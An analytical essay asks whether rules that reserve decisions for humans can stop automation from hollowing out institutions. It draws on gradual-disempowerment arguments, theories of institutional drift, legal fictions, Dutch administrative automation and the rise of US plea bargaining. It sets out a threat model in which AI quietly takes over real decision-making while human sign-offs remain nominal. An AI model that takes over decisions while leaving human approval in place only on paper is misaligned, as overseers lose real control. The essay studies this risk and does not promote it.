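# Can automation transform institutions without any regulator's approval?

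## The claim that approval rules keep people in charge

Legal systems reserve many acts for people. In most countries, only a judge may sentence a defendant, only a licensed clinician may prescribe a controlled drug, and only a qualified accountant may certify a large company's books. AI systems can now do much of the thinking behind these acts, but many people expect that even if software prepares the decision, a person will still make it because the law requires it. This expectation matters because researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. If approval rules hold, those transfers would at some point need the consent of a regulator, a court or a legislature, which could refuse.

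If only humans may legally judge, prescribe or certify, can human judgment still disappear from that work?

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who decides what, such as the criminal trial or the land register. (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the word a little more widely, for "the established ways we organize knowledge, work, and governance".) A gatekeeping rule is a legal rule that forbids an activity or decision unless an authority has approved it or a qualified human carries it out. Examples include licences, pre-market approval of medical devices and laws that require a human decision-maker.

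The formal rule is what should happen according to law, and the working practice is what officials, lawyers and firms routinely do. Practice can come to differ greatly from the rule without anyone repealing the rule. For example, the US Constitution still guarantees a jury trial in criminal cases, but most American convictions now rest on guilty pleas. A practice-led change occurs when many small changes in working practice make an institution work differently, and no prior decision authorised the overall change.

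### The case for gatekeeping

In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked readers of the *Wall Street Journal* to imagine everyone having a superintelligent lawyer. In *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2026) replied that such a lawyer does little good while a human attorney still has to file the motion. He thinks people in the technology industry put too much weight on the shortage of intelligence and too little on the ability to get a matter through procedures and offices. He sorts the legal requirements that favour humans into five kinds.

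- Who may act. An occupational licence reserves a whole activity, such as surveying, for the people who hold it. Rinehart considers this the strongest form of exclusion, since a machine cannot qualify on its own.
- Who must be present. Staffing rules put people on site whatever the equipment can do, like the American rule of two crew members on a freight train.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a human may issue the decision that has legal effect, as with a doctor's final diagnosis.
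- Who controls the machine. Someone must occupy the controlling role, as airline pilots do, even if that person does almost nothing in ordinary operation.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings and broker-dealers supervise trading algorithms, so that a person answers for the result.

About a fifth of all jobs require formal certification, according to Rinehart, and American states are still adding rules that require a human. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of when organisations replace staff with AI, treats licensing in medicine, law and accounting as a compliance risk in each substitution, so replacing a professional costs more than a comparison of prices would suggest.

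The five kinds of rule protect different things, though. Licensing stops a machine from practising independently, but it does not stop a licence-holder from relying on one. A rule about who decides guarantees only that a human issues the decision, so a doctor who adopts a software diagnosis after ten seconds' thought has complied with it. Rules about control and responsibility can require even less judgment. At minimum, they ensure that a person is present and that someone's name is on a form. None of this refutes Rinehart, who is writing about how deeply AI will transform the economy. Signature requirements alone could preserve a profession's jobs for decades. But the survival of those jobs does not show that people still exercise judgment in them, because a human decision can be nominal, meaning that a human signs or issues it but did not in substance make it.

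Other defenders of gatekeeping rely more on delay than on exclusion. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, and argue that in high-stakes work adoption lags by decades. Their evidence is a list of about 50 applications that predict individuals' behavior to inform decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

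Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason for the lag, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the variables in its training data was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows at the time a prediction would help. Regulators often turn such caution into law. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new rules to follow when new dangerous uses appear, as trading curbs followed the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

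The list of 50 applications shows that sophisticated models are arriving slowly, but it also shows about 50 ways of using a formula to help make decisions about people, most of them with serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such applications have proliferated. If a caseworker follows a simple regression, it can replace the caseworker's judgment as completely as a neural network can.

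Narayanan and Kapoor come close to their opponents' view of one kind of rule, the requirement that a human review and approve every AI decision. In most scenarios, they write, this arrangement either "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rather rely on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what a system can access. Two of the main arguments for gatekeeping therefore differ on the value of human approval. Rinehart counts the human who issues the decision among the law's protections, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that case-by-case approval protects much. They also caution that adoption might be so rapid that regulators could not step in until too late, although in April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

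*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) finds three bottlenecks between what AI can do and what legal clients get from it: regulation, adversarial dynamics and human involvement.

Regulation here mainly means the American law on unauthorised practice, which forbids nonlawyers to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances and in some jurisdictions makes it a felony. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people complete New York's check-box form for answering a debt-collection lawsuit. In 2022 a federal judge issued an injunction protecting the volunteers from this law, but an appeals court removed that protection in September 2025. It is unclear whether the same law covers chatbots, and that uncertainty alone deters some developers.

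The adversarial bottleneck exists because a lawsuit rewards being better than the other side. If both sides become more productive, each has to do more. Digital search could have made it cheaper to exchange documents before trial, but lawyers used the large volume of digital documents to run up each other's costs. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too limited for firm causal claims about digitisation.

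Human involvement limits the pace because judges need time to decide and parties need time to understand what they are signing. Of the three bottlenecks, this one bears most directly on judgment, and it is the weakest. Curl and colleagues write that it "would not apply if people were to forgo oversight", and they call their belief in human involvement normative, not empirical. They also describe courts that have already given up some oversight. Technology made it cheap for collectors to buy old debts and sue on them, and debt-collection suits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 percent of the defendants lose by default because they never respond. Some overwhelmed state courts delegated cases to court assistants, and others came to operate "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. If AI makes lawsuits even cheaper, the pressure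 on courts will grow. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel of two to five times as much litigation. They think judges should adopt AI by deliberate choice and not because they need to keep up, which is good advice but concedes that caseloads could force the decision.

By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still held that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the things that blunt AI's impact. This is plausible as a claim about pace, but such obstacles can make a change take forty years instead of five without altering the eventual outcome.

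### The case that the forms can outlast the control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the more basic question of why institutions serve people. Its argument has six steps.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states broadly produce outcomes people want, though not automatically. This property is called alignment in the argument, which does not mean that it is complete or that existing institutions are just.

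The paper distinguishes two ways that institutions are kept aligned with people's interests. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, regulating, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also stay in line implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse an order, delay it or soften a rule that would do harm. Even when a law's text is rigid, its application is "filtered through human discretion and judgment". According to the paper, most of the alignment between states and citizens comes from this dependence, which people overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

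The third step is that AI removes the dependence. Once machines do the work, the implicit pressure disappears and the explicit controls weaken. For example, a strike has little effect on an employer who needs no workers. The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, so it needs less tax from its citizens and tends to be more independent of them.

Fourth, where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Fifth, the economy, culture and the state affect one another. This step matters most for approval rules because it means that the rule-maker is part of the process. A company that profits from replacing people can spend part of the profit on changing the policy and public opinion that would have restrained it. The sixth step is the conclusion that if all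 three drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps irreversibly. This does not require an AI system to seize power or a sudden jump in capability.

Their passage on the legal system is short and conditional. AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and could come to draft legislation, interpret laws and make judicial decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would reduce human participation and discretion, and might make the law so complex that people could hardly deal with it directly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related concern, that AI agents might reason about law in ways other actors cannot understand. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, "and what the law even is". Every gatekeeping rule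 could stay in force in such a state, and human judges would still sign the judgments.

They include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their own remedies, but they expect measures that limit AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and firms may delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that limit AI influence may also lose economic ground to those that don't.

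*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by pointing out that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while actual power has moved elsewhere. The fact that people will still have these rights therefore cannot settle whether they will remain in charge.

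*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful than either. It argues that people could be disempowered while keeping formal authority if they permanently lost both effective influence and any realistic means of restoring it. But people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and the rules, so depending on machines doesn't necessarily disempower them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. That is a reasonable criticism of a forecast, but it doesn't address how people could lose influence if progress did continue.

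The evidence for the mechanism is also thin, at least for law. We can learn something about governments and taxpayers from rentier states, but very little about courts, registries or licensing boards. Kulveit and colleagues also treat two separate claims as one. The first is that a formal control can stay in place while the decision it is meant to control passes to someone or something else. The second is that an institution which no longer needs people will stop serving them. There is little historical evidence to test the second claim, because no such institution has existed. We can study the first, because legal institutions have been changing under stable rules for centuries and have left records.

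### Five questions for any historical case

A case bears on that claim to the extent that it gives clear answers to five questions.

1. Was the formal rule unchanged, or merely silent? If practice moved away from a rule that stayed on the books, the case counts heavily against gatekeeping. If no rule ever covered the matter, it counts for less, because there was no gate to get past.
2. Did anyone authorise the change beforehand? Approval of one tool or one step is not approval of the whole. A legislature that debated the end result and voted for it has exercised control, whether or not it chose well.
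3. Did the change come in small steps? Small steps matter because each may fall below the point at which anyone has to ask permission. One large, plainly illegal change that a regulator missed is a story about enforcement.
4. Did the real decision-maker change, and by a measurable amount? Useful measures include the share of cases that each route disposes of, the time an official spends on a file, and how often officials depart from a recommendation. Agreement alone proves little, since an official may have checked the recommendation and found it right.
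5. What happened when an authority finally examined the practice? It may have reversed the change, demanded proper authorisation, or accepted what had by then become common, which is ratification. Uber and Airbnb are modern examples of ratification: as Curl and colleagues tell it, both companies absorbed fines and grew so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they were doing. Where ratification is the usual ending, the power to refuse existed mostly on paper.

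Even a case with damning answers to all five questions doesn't show how often approval rules fail. People find such cases by looking for institutions that changed. If a licensing rule worked for eighty years, there was no lawsuit or inquiry about it, and probably no historian wrote about it. Records of AI failures have a similar defect. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists consider newsworthy. Ten well-documented failures could have come from a dozen rules or from ten thousand. They can refute the claim that a rule requiring a human makes the loss of human judgment impossible, and they can show how the loss came about. Comparing them with cases in which the rules held may suggest what made the difference, but it can't give a failure rate if someone picked both sets of cases by hand.

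## Theories of how an institution changes while its rules stay the same

The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case, and usually other people apply it. Those people have to decide what the rule covers and how strictly to enforce it. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen expect slow change to begin in this gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. They think the gap is permanent because people gain or lose depending on how a rule is read, and so keep contesting its meaning. Others have assumed that more formal rules would close the gap.

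### Four types of gradual change

They distinguish four types of change by what happens to the old rule.

- Layering puts new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. The Victorian jurist Maine, in *Ancient Law* (1861), describes a legal example in equity, the principles that English Chancellors applied alongside the ordinary law and treated as superior to it.
- Drift leaves the wording alone while conditions change around it, so that the rule has a different effect. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by not giving the cities more parliamentary seats as people moved there.
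- Conversion also leaves the wording alone, but people put it to a new use. One line of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Reformers relied on it for labour rights in the 1930s and for civil rights in the 1960s.
- Displacement removes the old rules and puts others in their place. In 1990 the Netherlands took traffic offences out of the criminal law and made them a matter for administrative fines, a change that Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe in detail.

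Only drift and conversion leave the rules unchanged. Layering and displacement need new rules, and usually someone with authority has to make them, so a change can be gradual and still fully authorised. Mahoney and Thelen use the example of the British House of Lords, which lost powers in 1911, gained life peers in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around the end of the century. Parliament legislated for each step over some ninety years.

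In their account, the type of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block a change and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rule.

| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

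Strong defenders of a rule can stop opponents from repealing it, and often from openly reinterpreting it. Neglect is harder to stop, because keeping an old rule effective in new conditions takes work. If the rule leaves room for discretion, the likely result is drift. If it leaves little room, opponents have no loose wording or lax enforcement to exploit, so they add new rules alongside it. When defenders are weak, opponents can replace a tight rule or put a loose one to a new use.

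A law that requires a human decision-maker usually belongs in the top row of the table, because courts and professions defend it and amending it takes legislation. According to the table, these defenders can protect the law's wording, but drift is still possible wherever the law is loose about what counts as a decision. To protect the practice as well, they need a veto over how officials apply the law, and Mahoney and Thelen accept that some have one. A court has such a veto if it can annul a decision because nobody considered the file, provided that someone brings the case.

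Suppose a statute requires an officer to decide each benefit application, and the agency buys software that proposes an outcome for the officer to accept. This is conversion if the agency deliberately interprets "decide" to include accepting a proposal. It is drift if caseloads grow, the software improves, officers spend less time on each file, and nobody with the power to revise the statute does so. Automation under an unchanged statute probably starts as drift more often than as conversion, because drift can happen without a plan. Mahoney and Thelen note that a change may be a by-product of struggles in which no party wanted it.

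Their example of drift in property law comes from Ato Onoma's research on Kenya. Kenya had introduced land documents, and con men sold forged ones to people who trusted such papers. Politicians neglected the problem, and some adopted similar methods, protecting people's property in return for political support. The system stayed in place, but each forgery gave people less reason to trust the documents, which also threatened the con men's business. An agency whose decisions are human in name only relies on trust in a similar way, since people may accept a refusal more readily if they think an official has read their file.

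### Legal fictions

Lawyers described how rules can change while their wording stays the same long before political scientists did. Maine used "legal fiction" for any assumption that hides, or pretends to hide, a change in how a rule operates when the wording has not changed. He thought that legal systems adapt to society through fictions, equity and legislation, always in that order. Equity and legislation change the law openly, whereas with a fiction everyone keeps reciting the old rule, which has become "a mere shell" over a new one.

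In Maine's chief Roman example, even the people who made the law changed. The Twelve Tables, Rome's oldest code, remained the official text, and jurists presented their opinions as explanations of it. But in practice they extended the code, limited it and sometimes overrode it. The jurists were private lawyers, not judges, yet a famous jurist's opinions had almost the force of a statute.

The English action of ejectment, which began as a remedy for tenants, is a clearer example. The legal historian Maitland explains that a tenant with a fixed-term lease could at first only sue the landlord for breaking the agreement. Around 1237 the chief justice, William Raleigh, devised a new writ (the document that starts a lawsuit) that let a tenant recover the land itself, at least from an ejector whose claim to the land came from the landlord, such as a buyer. The writ changed the tenant's right without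 legislation or any intention to create a new right, because a tenant who can recover the land has something closer to property than to a contract.

Tenants eventually had a simpler and faster procedure than landowners did, and landowners began to borrow it, according to *Ejectment*, an entry in the reference work The Law Practice of Abraham Lincoln. *Actions For The Recovery Of Land*, a chapter in an old property-law textbook, describes how they did it.

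1. A claims to own land that B occupies. A enters the land with a friend, C, and grants C a lease for one year.
2. B throws C out.
3. C sues B for the eviction, as any tenant may.
4. To show that the lease was valid, C has to prove that A owned the land. The court therefore settles the question of ownership in a case that is formally about a one-year lease.

In time the parties stopped acting this out. A merely alleged the lease, the entry and the eviction, and the court did not allow B to deny them. C became an invented person called John Doe. Illinois ended the need for invented names in 1839, and England did so in 1852. Both kept the action, so their legislatures ratified what the courts had already done. *Surviving Fictions*, an American law review article, quotes the view that judges used procedural fictions to make useful reforms long before a legislature would approve them, and agrees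 with another writer that the drawbacks were very serious.

Maine rejected Jeremy Bentham's view of fictions as simple fraud, because early societies that disliked open change had few other ways to improve their law. But he thought fictions indefensible in a modern system, since they make it hard to know which rule operates.

Ejectment is a good example of practice-led change on most of the five questions. The forms survived, nobody authorised the result beforehand, the steps were small and the legislature ratified the existing practice. But the decision-maker stayed the same, because the courts decided who owned the land both before and after. The fiction also deceived nobody in the courtroom, since every lawyer knew that John Doe did not exist. An applicant who receives a refusal, by contrast, usually cannot tell whether the official who signed it had read the application.

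### From officials to screens to software

In some large public agencies, the power to decide cases passed from one group of people to another. Bovens and Zouridis describe three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officials deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials fill in fixed templates on a computer, which does much or all of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides individual cases, and discretion lies with the people who design it.

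The Dutch student grants office started as a street-level bureaucracy. Officials knew many of the applicants, sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. A woman might get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

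The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step then required it to standardise the step before. To print decisions in a standard layout, the office needed standard categories of outcome, which let it assess more cases by a standard method. That method determined exactly what information the office needed, so it could standardise data collection too. The number of applicants was also growing. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision.

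A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment process in detail. Form processors replaced the previous officials, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the computer's decision. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, even the form processors started to disappear, because students entered their own data and the system took the rest from tax and municipal records.

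The officials had been reduced to pressing a button some years before the Act, so the Act ratified a change that had largely happened. Bovens and Zouridis write that the responsible politicians and administrators approved changes to the rules and spending on computers along the way, but that nobody ever explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable. The case is weaker on measurement, because they do not report how often officials rejected the computer's proposals or how long they spent on each one.

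The Netherlands, by contrast, introduced a new law and a new information system for traffic fines together in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided if the driver still refused to pay. These offices had computerised their records from the end of the 1970s, but people still judged the cases. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central collection agency sent out fines without human intervention. The fine for exceeding the limit by 15 kilometres an hour was fixed, whatever the circumstances. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might previously have paid less, but the new law ruled that out.

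The traffic reform removed human judgment faster than the grants office had, but the legislature approved it, so it is poor evidence that judgment can disappear without permission. It does show that lawmakers may give permission when the alternative is paying people to judge a very large number of routine cases.

The designers have discretion because turning a statute into exact instructions requires them to define every vague term. In the student grants system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts that the law did not support, was a far larger failure of this sort. A mistake in the software can affect every applicant until someone challenges it, rather than only the cases handled by one official who misreads a rule.

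*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates the account. In 2014 computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases, and they decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Software also chose which cases officials would see. Yet ministers and senior managers still held formal authority, and had to approve every new application of the technology. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed small changes for managers to adopt. The developers had no formal power to decide, but in practice they steered much of the software's development. In the child benefit and tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process, so it is hard to see how a manager could have checked those rules.

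Not every study finds that officials lost their discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite work on inspectors who acted strategically to protect theirs. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that computers had hidden discretion at the front line instead of moving it. The theory covers only large agencies that make thousands of similar decisions, and it fits best where the law has an if-then structure that programmers can copy. Zouridis and colleagues make no claims about courts, schools or social work.

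Replacing officials' judgment with software did not always harm the public. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors came where the software gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. For this reason, Bovens and Zouridis suspect that the screen-level stage is the worst of the three. If they are right, a law that merely requires an official to issue the decision could keep an agency at the stage where mistakes are most likely.

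### How small steps can avoid review

Requiring approval for large changes does not stop a long series of small ones. The following numbers are hypothetical.

In a hypothetical office, people judge 1,000 cases a year individually. The office must get an outside review for any software change that moves 25 percent or more of the remaining individually judged cases to default processing, in which the software's answer stands unless someone objects. It makes 15 changes that each move 10 percent of those cases, so none requires a review. People judge 900 cases after the first change, 810 after the second, and 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* changes. After all 15, they judge about 206 cases a year, almost four fifths fewer than at the start.

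If the rule measured change from the original 1,000 cases, the running totals would be 10 percent, 19 percent and 27.1 percent. The third change would trigger a review while people still judged 729 cases. Lowering the threshold for a single change to 15 percent would not help, because all 15 changes would still pass. Under the 25 percent rule, an office could move faster by making six changes of 24 percent each, which would leave people judging about 193 cases.

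Measuring from the original baseline works only if somebody preserves the original figure. If each approval resets it, the office can start again from a lower number. The rule also has to count judgments rather than signatures. If an officer clicks "accept" on all 1,000 cases without judging them, the office will still record 1,000 human decisions every year, and neither version of the rule will trigger a review.

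The arithmetic assumes that every change goes in the same direction and that the software never runs out of cases it can handle. Real offices may reach a point where the software can't handle the remaining cases. Dutch officials, for example, still decided many child benefit claims with an international element because the data were missing or the law was too complicated or expensive to program.

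Medieval England tried a rule that allowed small changes and reserved larger ones for Parliament. By the reign of Edward I, Maitland writes, people had learnt that whoever can invent new remedies can also create new rights, and they no longer wanted judges or the chancellor to have that power. A statute of 1285 let the clerks who issued writs adapt an existing one to a similar case. If they could not agree, they had to refer the matter to the next Parliament. Maitland doubts that the statute gave the clerks much freedom, and he thinks they made little use of it, with one great exception. Lawyers came to treat the statute as the authority for varying the writ of trespass to suit special cases. By about the end of the Middle Ages, these variations had become a new form of action, which branched into actions for breach of contract, deceit, slander and libel.

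Judges could quash a clerk's writ if they thought it contrary to law, and in the later Middle Ages they were conservative about it. But they judged one writ at a time, and nobody had to rule on whether the variations together amounted to the kind of invention that the rule-makers had wanted to stop.

### When rules do constrain change

Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, objects that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to change. They tend to treat a stable rule as masking hidden drift or conversion, which leaves out the ordinary outcome in which a rule stays the same and people keep obeying it. He argues that the theories cover reformers much more fully than the people who successfully resist them, and so cannot predict when a rule will hold. He does not deny that gradual change is common.

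One of his answers is that rules hold better when many connected laws use the same categories in the same way. People get used to the categories, and courts and officials risk their reputations by departing from them. Precedent strengthens the effect because following earlier rulings saves judges work and makes them look bound by the law.

His example is the German system for defending democracy against extremists. Since 1949 the constitution, statutes and court decisions have drawn the same line between legitimate politics and attacks on the "liberal-democratic fundamental order", in areas as different as party bans, public assembly and civil service jobs. Enforcement has been uneven and often controversial. In the early 2000s the Constitutional Court rejected a request to ban the far-right NPD because the police had placed so many informers in the party. Yet the line did not move, and a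 later request to ban the party had broad political support. Some disobedience does not necessarily mean that an institution is changing into something else.

Capoccia's argument implies that drift through automation should meet more resistance in courts than in benefit offices. Constitutions, procedural codes and legal education all treat the judge as the person who decides a case, whereas an officer's duty to decide a benefit claim may rest on a single clause. The American shift from jury trials to guilty pleas fits poorly with this expectation.

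Capoccia also argues that people in power can preserve an institution if they control when reform happens. Public anger rarely lasts, so they can promise action and wait. French governments in the 2000s repeatedly responded to scandals over executive pay by referring the issue to industry committees, and companies avoided substantial compulsory limits. In a dispute over automation, a profession that controls the timetable could use this tactic to delay permission for AI, and an agency that has already automated its decisions could use it to outlast demands to bring human judgment back.

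Scholars can also apply the labels to almost anything once the outcome is known. Ejectment is conversion if one follows the tenants' remedy, which landowners put to a new use, but it looks more like displacement if one follows the landowners' older actions that it pushed aside. Capoccia points out that calling a change transformative may be a matter of semantics unless people first agree on what is essential to the institution. Discretion is hard to measure too, and scholars may be tempted to infer that a rule left a lot of it because the practice drifted, which makes the two-by-two table true by definition. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann's review of this literature from 2005 to 2015, lists three long-standing criticisms: unclear concepts, too static a model of how people act, and little analytical power.

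When a law requires a human decision, the essential element could be that a person considers the facts of the case and can change the result. Researchers could settle on that definition before they look at any outcomes.

The theories and the arithmetic show that an institution can change fundamentally without prior approval, but not how often this happens. To estimate how often, researchers would need a list of rules requiring human decisions, compiled by someone who didn't know what later happened to those rules.

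## Court archives: how guilty pleas replaced jury trials in the United States

Two parts of the Constitution give Americans accused of a crime the right to a jury trial. Article III requires juries for "all Crimes, except in Cases of Impeachment", and the Sixth Amendment guarantees one in "all criminal prosecutions". Both texts date from the eighteenth century and are still in force.

Very few convictions now come from juries. Federal courts sentenced defendants in 66,662 cases in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. The commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* lists guilty pleas in 97.7 percent of those cases and trials in the other 1,563. Even in murder cases, three quarters of the people sentenced had pleaded guilty. In immigration cases, the largest group, 99.7 percent had. These figures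 exclude acquittals because the commission counts only people who were sentenced.

State courts, which handle most criminal cases, look much the same. Juries produced 498 of North Carolina's 26,079 felony convictions, about 2 percent, according to the UNC School of Government's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report*. Nationally, *The Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports that juries decide 2 percent of felony cases and 1 percent of misdemeanour cases. Those are shares of all cases, including those prosecutors drop, so the rest did not all end in guilty pleas. The same study estimates that state courts held 148,558 civil and criminal jury trials in 2007 and 125,222 in 2019.

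Lawyers and judges made this change without machines, using pens and printed forms, and in some places they had largely finished by 1900. The case is therefore a test not of automation but of whether changes in practice can reduce a human role protected by the Constitution to a remnant while the law stays the same.

A defendant could still be convicted without a jury by pleading guilty. In *On the Myth of Written Constitutions*, the legal historian Langbein accepts that the framers allowed this, but argues that they had no reason to foresee officials pressing people to do it. In the few eighteenth-century English cases he found where a defendant tried to plead guilty to a serious crime, the judge urged the defendant to withdraw the plea and go to the jury. Under the American guarantee, only the accused could give up the jury, and the history of plea bargaining is largely about how other people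 came to influence that choice.

### Bargains over liquor

The most detailed evidence comes from a single county, Middlesex in Massachusetts. In *Plea Bargaining's Triumph* (2000), Fisher, a Stanford law professor and former prosecutor in the county, reported on 4,142 cases from its middle-tier courts between 1789 and 1910. These courts held jury trials and heard all but the most serious crimes. Fisher also examined several hundred cases from neighbouring Essex County and from the state's highest court, which tried murders until 1891.

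In 1789–90, 73 percent of adjudicated cases ended in a guilty plea, and in 1799–1800, 66 percent did, although those periods had only 22 and 32 adjudicated cases. A case counts as adjudicated if the defendant went to trial or pleaded guilty or no contest, a plea that accepts punishment without admitting guilt. The share of guilty pleas then fell for decades, stayed low through the middle of the nineteenth century and rose steeply from the 1870s, reaching some 87 percent in 1900.

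Anyone who compared only the first and last years would see a modest increase in guilty pleas and miss what changed in between. Fisher thinks most of the early defendants pleaded guilty because they had no lawyer and no hope, since they seem to have received no lighter sentences than people who lost at trial. As more defendants hired lawyers, more risked a trial. By the end of the century a plea usually earned a reward, a new practice that had begun in alcohol cases.

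For most crimes, Massachusetts judges could choose any sentence up to a maximum. A prosecutor who offered to drop a charge could promise very little, because the judge might be harsh on the remaining charges or might have been lenient anyway. But the liquor laws set a fixed fine for almost every offence, so prosecutors could determine the punishment by choosing the charges.

Samuel Dana, the county's first public prosecutor, used this power in 1808 against Josiah Stevens, whom he had charged with four counts of selling alcohol without a licence. Stevens pleaded no contest to one count, and Dana dropped the other three. Stevens paid a $6.67 fine and $47.12 in costs. Dana also set the costs, so he could adjust the total a defendant owed even when the judge had a little discretion over the fine.

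Asahel Huntington, who held the post from the early 1830s, made the method routine by having the charges printed. His 1843 form had five counts, with blanks for names and dates. The first count carried a fine of $100 and the others $20 each. A defendant convicted on all five would owe $180 before costs, and no judge could reduce it. A defendant who pleaded guilty to a single $20 count could usually get the $100 count dropped. Daniel McCrillis chose a trial in 1849, lost on four counts, and paid $160 plus $88.05 in costs.

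Fisher calls a case a "clear plea bargain" when the clerk recorded what the defendant received for the plea. He found 49 of them in the years he sampled up to 1849, including 33 liquor cases. Clear plea bargains made up 24 percent of adjudicated liquor cases and under 3 percent of the rest.

In 1859 a later prosecutor, Isaac Morse, tried to start similar bargaining over break-ins by charging most defendants with both a night-time and a daytime offence, then offering to drop one. Only 4 of 39 cases ended in such a deal, and none of those four defendants had a lawyer. The maximum sentence for a night-time break-in was much higher, but judges rarely imposed sentences close to it, so Morse had little to offer defendants.

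Murder cases followed the same pattern. Until 1858 every murder conviction carried a death sentence, and a prosecutor could spare a defendant by accepting a plea to manslaughter. Barney Goulding, charged with beating his wife to death, got two years in 1848. In 1858 the legislature divided murder into two degrees, the second carrying life imprisonment, which gave prosecutors an intermediate offer. The share of murder cases ending in such bargains rose from zero in the 1830s to 47 percent in the 1860s.

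Prosecutors had clear reasons to want these deals. They worked part-time, had no staff, and earned much of their living from private civil cases, which had to wait until the criminal cases were finished. The Middlesex caseload rose from 101 in 1843 to 443 in 1849. In 1843 the legislature also cut most district attorneys' pay from $1,000 to $700, and one calculated that he was now earning 88 cents a case.

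### Cases "on file"

In 1844 a committee of the Massachusetts House investigated Huntington for settling liquor cases too cheaply. He admitted the practice and said he had a legal right to do it. The committee cleared him the next year and warmly praised his method, noting that he had used it openly and with the knowledge of the courts and the bar.

This official approval weakens any claim that bargaining spread entirely without the legislature's knowledge. But the committee approved only one prosecutor's way of handling one kind of minor offence, and the full legislature soon restricted the practice. When it prohibited alcohol in 1852, it also barred prosecutors from dropping liquor charges without the court's consent. The effect was immediate. The county's prosecutor handled 482 cases in 1853, and the record books show only one bargain of the old type, in a forgery case.

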